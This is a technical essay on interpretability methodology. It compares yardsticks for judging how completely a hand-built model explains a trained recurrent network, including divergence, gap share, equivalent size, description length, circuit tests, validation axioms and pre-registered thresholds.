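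The spread in scores can therefore be much smaller than the differences between the networks, so it would be better to measure the divergence from the network to its retrained copies. If the copies diverge from it by an average of 0.08 bits per character, a hand-built model that diverges by 0.07 is as good a stand-in as another training run. This standard is sensible for an account of what networks of this type have in common, but too loose for an account of one particular network, which must also explain that network's peculiarities.

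### Share of the gap and equivalent size

The share of the gap closed can test a claim that an account is approximately complete. Here the share is 88%, but it depends so heavily on the baseline that a threshold such as 80% is meaningless without a specified baseline.

There is also no obvious threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that a circuit, a part of a network that researchers believe produces some behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. The 88% figure is higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because it measures bits over a whole text rather than variance in one behaviour.

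A percentage also gives every bit equal weight, though some are harder to gain than others. A lookup table gets most of the way from guessing to a trained network, and the last few hundredths of a bit may take most of the weights and most of the training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, expressed this difficulty in terms of training compute. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with such a reconstruction, using a dictionary of 16 million features, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Setting that activity to zero raises the loss, and the reconstruction avoided 98.2% of that increase. Yet the resulting loss was what a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute would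 have reached. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing the activity does so much harm that even a very poor explanation scores well by comparison.

For a recurrent network, the evaluator can train the same design at several sizes and find the one that scores 1.56. Foerster and colleagues' results on Text8 allow a rough estimate. Their LSTM scored 1.85 with 80,000 weights and 1.59 with up to 1.28 million, an improvement of about 0.065 BPC per doubling. At that rate, a gap of 0.06 corresponds to a little less than one doubling, so the hand-built model does about as well as a trained network half the size. Each doubling usually improves the score less as networks grow, so the same gap in a large network would probably correspond to more doublings.

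The result depends on which network design is used for the comparison. Foerster and colleagues' switched networks improved by about 0.085 per doubling in size, which would put the hand-built model level with a network about 60% of the size. Lizaire and colleagues found that deep versions of a plain recurrent network beat shallow ones with the same number of weights in almost every case. S4, a more recent recurrent design, did worse than both other designs they tested when it had fewer than a million weights. The comparison should therefore use the trained network's own design and training procedure, which takes a lot of computation.

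Equivalent size is the easiest of these measures of lost performance to understand, but like the score, it does not show where the loss occurs. A half-size network and a hand-built model can lose the same 0.06 in completely different places. It is also unclear what fraction of the trained network's size should count as a pass. For natural text, a hand-built model that performed as well as a half-size network would be a remarkable achievement but still incomplete.

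### Total length

Over a million characters, a gap of 0.06 bits per character adds up to 60,000 bits, or 7,500 bytes. The total-length yardstick adds the number of bits needed to write down the account, much as ARC's surprise accounting does, so every exception the builder includes increases the total. A rule that takes 2,000 bits to state and reduces the gap by 0.01 saves 10,000 bits, so it belongs in the account. If it reduced the gap by only 0.001, it would save 1,000 bits, which is less than its own length, and should be left out.

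As a test that an account can pass or fail, total length depends too much on the amount of text. Suppose that the account takes 100,000 bits and the network has a million weights of 32 bits each. On the million test characters, the account and its extra errors come to 160,000 bits, against 32 million for the network's weights. By this measure the account is an overwhelming success. After about 530 million characters, the extra errors outweigh the saving and the network becomes the shorter description. Nothing about the account has changed in between. (Storing each weight in 32 bits is also wasteful, and a better code for the weights would bring the crossing point forward.)

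Total length works better for choosing between two accounts on the same text, provided that the network itself generated the text.

### Tests for circuits

Researchers who study transformers have tried to turn such judgements into formal tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits, each a subset of a transformer's connections. To run a circuit alone, they filled in the activity on every other connection from an altered input or set it to zero. They had three strict tests:

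- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole network should each do better than the other about half the time, with anything from 40% to 60% acceptable.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining connections should be unrelated to that of the whole network.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing most connections that the researchers added at random.

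Two circuits that programmers had compiled into a transformer passed all three tests. None of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed the equivalence test. The one for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the two in GPT-2 passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from one of the GPT-2 circuits without making it less faithful. But both GPT-2 circuits matched the network better than random circuits did, even those containing 90% of the network's connections.

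The equivalence test counts how often each model does better and ignores by how much, so its result for the 1.50/1.56 case can depend on the unit of comparison. If the differences between the two models at single characters follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the network does better on about 55% of characters. That is within the tolerance, so the hand-built model passes, although the gap between the models is at least 12 standard errors. On blocks of 10,000 characters the hand-built model fails, because the network would do better on about 88% of the blocks even if the characters were strongly correlated.

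Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the evaluator didn't find a difference, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass.

Their more flexible tests are a better template for testing hand-built automata, because the evaluator chooses what the automaton is compared with. For example, the evaluator could generate 100 automata with the same number of states but arbitrary transitions, and fit each one's probabilities to the network as the builder's were fitted. The builder's automaton would have to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the usual 5% level, that it beats more than 90% of such automata. This is a weak requirement for an account that claims to be complete, but an account that fails it has no evidence in favour of its states.

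When two serious candidate accounts have similar discrepancies, their ranking deserves less trust. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of transformer circuits of the same size, found by the same automated method. The worse circuit diverged less from the full network in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

### A tolerance for every step

An account could also state how often each of its internal steps may be wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, call the field's existing standards ad hoc and propose four axioms, each with an error tolerance ε. The axioms need two translations: one turns the network's internal activity into the account's states, and the other turns a state back into activity. The scheme fits a recurrent network if each character counts as one step. For the two-state parity account, the axioms would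 require the following on at least a fraction 1 - ε of inputs:

- After any number of characters, the network's hidden state translates to the state that the account has reached by itself.
- Starting from the translation of the network's current hidden state, one step of the account leads to the translation of its next one.
- If the account processes the start of the string and the network takes over from there, the network's final output stays the same.
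- If the account replaces the network for one character only, the final output stays the same.

Small errors on single steps can add up over a whole string. If an account has a 1% chance of going wrong at each character and never recovers from a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of still being right after 100 characters. It can therefore satisfy the single-step axiom with ε = 0.01 and fail the whole-string axiom badly. Palumbo and colleagues argue that researchers who check components one at a time miss this accumulation of errors.

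An evaluator can easily check an axiom by running a sample of inputs and counting the violations. If 300 of 10,000 inputs violate it, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.4%. That result is within a limit of 5% promised by the builder, but not within one of 2%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to accounts of two small transformers, one that adds numbers modulo a fixed number and one that decides whether short logical formulas can be true, and present evidence that both accounts satisfy them.

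The axioms depend on whether two outputs are equal, so for a text predictor they would compare only the most likely characters. Two models that give the letter "e" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 could count as agreeing, even though their log losses differ by more than a bit whenever an "e" follows. An evaluator could instead count a violation whenever the divergence at a position exceeds some limit, but would then have to choose both the limit and ε, and the axioms don't determine either.

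### A claim about closing brackets

All of these yardsticks apply to the model as a whole, and they can fail completely on a narrow claim. Suppose that closing brackets make up 0.5% of the test text, and that the account says how the network anticipates them. If the account is wrong and the hand-built model pays 2 extra bits on each one, its overall score changes by

0.005 × 2 = 0.01 BPC

Repairing the fault would raise the share of the gap closed from 88% to 90%. That improvement is one standard deviation across seeds and a sixth of the remaining gap. With strongly correlated characters, it is only two standard errors. An evaluator looking at the overall score could easily miss a total failure of the account's only claim.

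The failure is obvious when the loss is measured only on the brackets. A million characters contain 5,000 brackets. If the extra loss per bracket has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard error of its mean is about 0.03 bits, and an average extra loss of 2 bits is about 70 times that.

However, scoring only the closing brackets rewards a model that expects them everywhere. If a model gives a closing bracket probability 0.005 in every context, raising that to 0.05 improves its score by 3.3 bits on every closing bracket but worsens it by about 0.07 bits on every other character, making the overall score worse by 0.05 BPC. To avoid this, the evaluator should choose positions by the text before them, such as every position with a bracket open and a similar set with none open, and score whatever comes next.

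Those scores measure how closely the hand-built model's bracket predictions match the network's. Testing whether the named units produce the network's predictions requires interventions with a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a standard for claims about how language models explain their own decisions, and its central idea also applies here. Changing almost any part of a network disturbs its output somewhat, so an effect counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a matched change that leaves out the variable in question.

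To test the bracket units, a researcher would copy their values from a text with an open bracket into a text without one. As a control, the researcher would copy them between two texts with no open bracket that otherwise differ in the same ways, such as length and position in the line. If the first change moves the bracket predictions by 1.8 bits and the control moves them by 0.3, then 1.5 bits of the effect support the claim. If both move them by 1.8 bits, the test provides no evidence that the units store anything about brackets.

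None of this depends on the overall gap. The bracket claim could hold up in a hand-built model that scores 1.90 and fail in one that scores 1.50.

### Fixing the threshold first

An evaluator must choose a baseline, a smoothing constant, a test text and a metric. With three reasonable baselines, three constants, two texts and two metrics, one comparison can be reported in 36 ways. Someone who sees all 36 results before choosing a threshold can usually find a combination under which the account passes, without doing anything that looks improper. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices in circuit analysis and found that the evidence did not hold across them, although every variation was defensible.

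McCann's study comes closest to setting a numerical threshold in advance. It sets four thresholds for an account of a transformer with about 104,000 weights that reads three types of bracket. The most relevant threshold required the average KL divergence between the correct algorithm's answers and the network's to be below 0.0001. The measured divergence was 1.74 times that limit, and McCann reports it as a miss. Without a stated threshold, readers would probably have taken such a small divergence for perfect agreement.

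The study also shows that a strict threshold can test the wrong thing. The algorithm assigns probability 1 to the right answer every time, so its divergence from the network equals the network's loss on the task. More training might have brought the divergence under the threshold without improving the account. McCann had already replaced the penalty planned for training because it would have kept the loss at about ten times the threshold. McCann points out that the account automatically passed the other three thresholds, which concerned weights and the effects of interventions, because it was the trained network itself, rewritten with labels.

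A figure like 0.0001 would also be useless for natural text, where a divergence of 0.06 bits would exceed it several hundred times. A builder who claims approximate completeness for a text model could instead commit to two limits, for example, on a named text that nobody has used for fitting. The model's divergence from the network would be no larger than that of the network's retrained copies, and no single kind of context would account for more than a quarter of the model's divergence. These limits are as arbitrary as any others, but stating them before the test lets others object to them and prevents the builder from quietly reducing the claim afterwards to whatever the model achieved.

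### Corrections that rescue any account

After a failure, the builder can add a correction. Some corrections are discoveries, but a builder who can add unlimited corrections can make any account fit. For example, a table that stores the network's own prediction at each of the million test positions reduces the discrepancy to zero, whatever the hand-built model predicts. Testing on new text would expose this table, but not a milder version, such as an adjustment to the probabilities for every combination of the last three characters, because those adjustments also improve the fit on new text.

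A useful check is to apply the same fitted adjustments to the baseline. Suppose they improve the hand-built model from 1.56 to 1.51 bits per character, and the baseline from 2.00 to 1.52. The adjustments can then produce nearly all of the improvement without the account's mechanism, which lowers the adjusted score by only 0.01 bits per character.

*Evaluating Explanations* offers a more general criterion, borrowed from the physicist David Deutsch: a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

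log(accuracy) - complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. No small edit should then improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity. This is the same trade-off as total length with the sign reversed, so it also depends on how much data there is and how one measures complexity.

They also give a test for ad hoc additions, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An addition is ad hoc if it explains the awkward data but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any reason to expect it. For example, a builder might see that the network loses track of parity after ten 1s and add the rule "after ten 1s, give both characters probability 1/2". This describes the fault without explaining it. If the builder can instead show from the weights that the stored value shrinks at every 1 and becomes too small to read after the tenth,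 the rule follows from the mechanism. It also brings a new, testable prediction that the network should lose track sooner if someone edits the weight so that the value shrinks faster.
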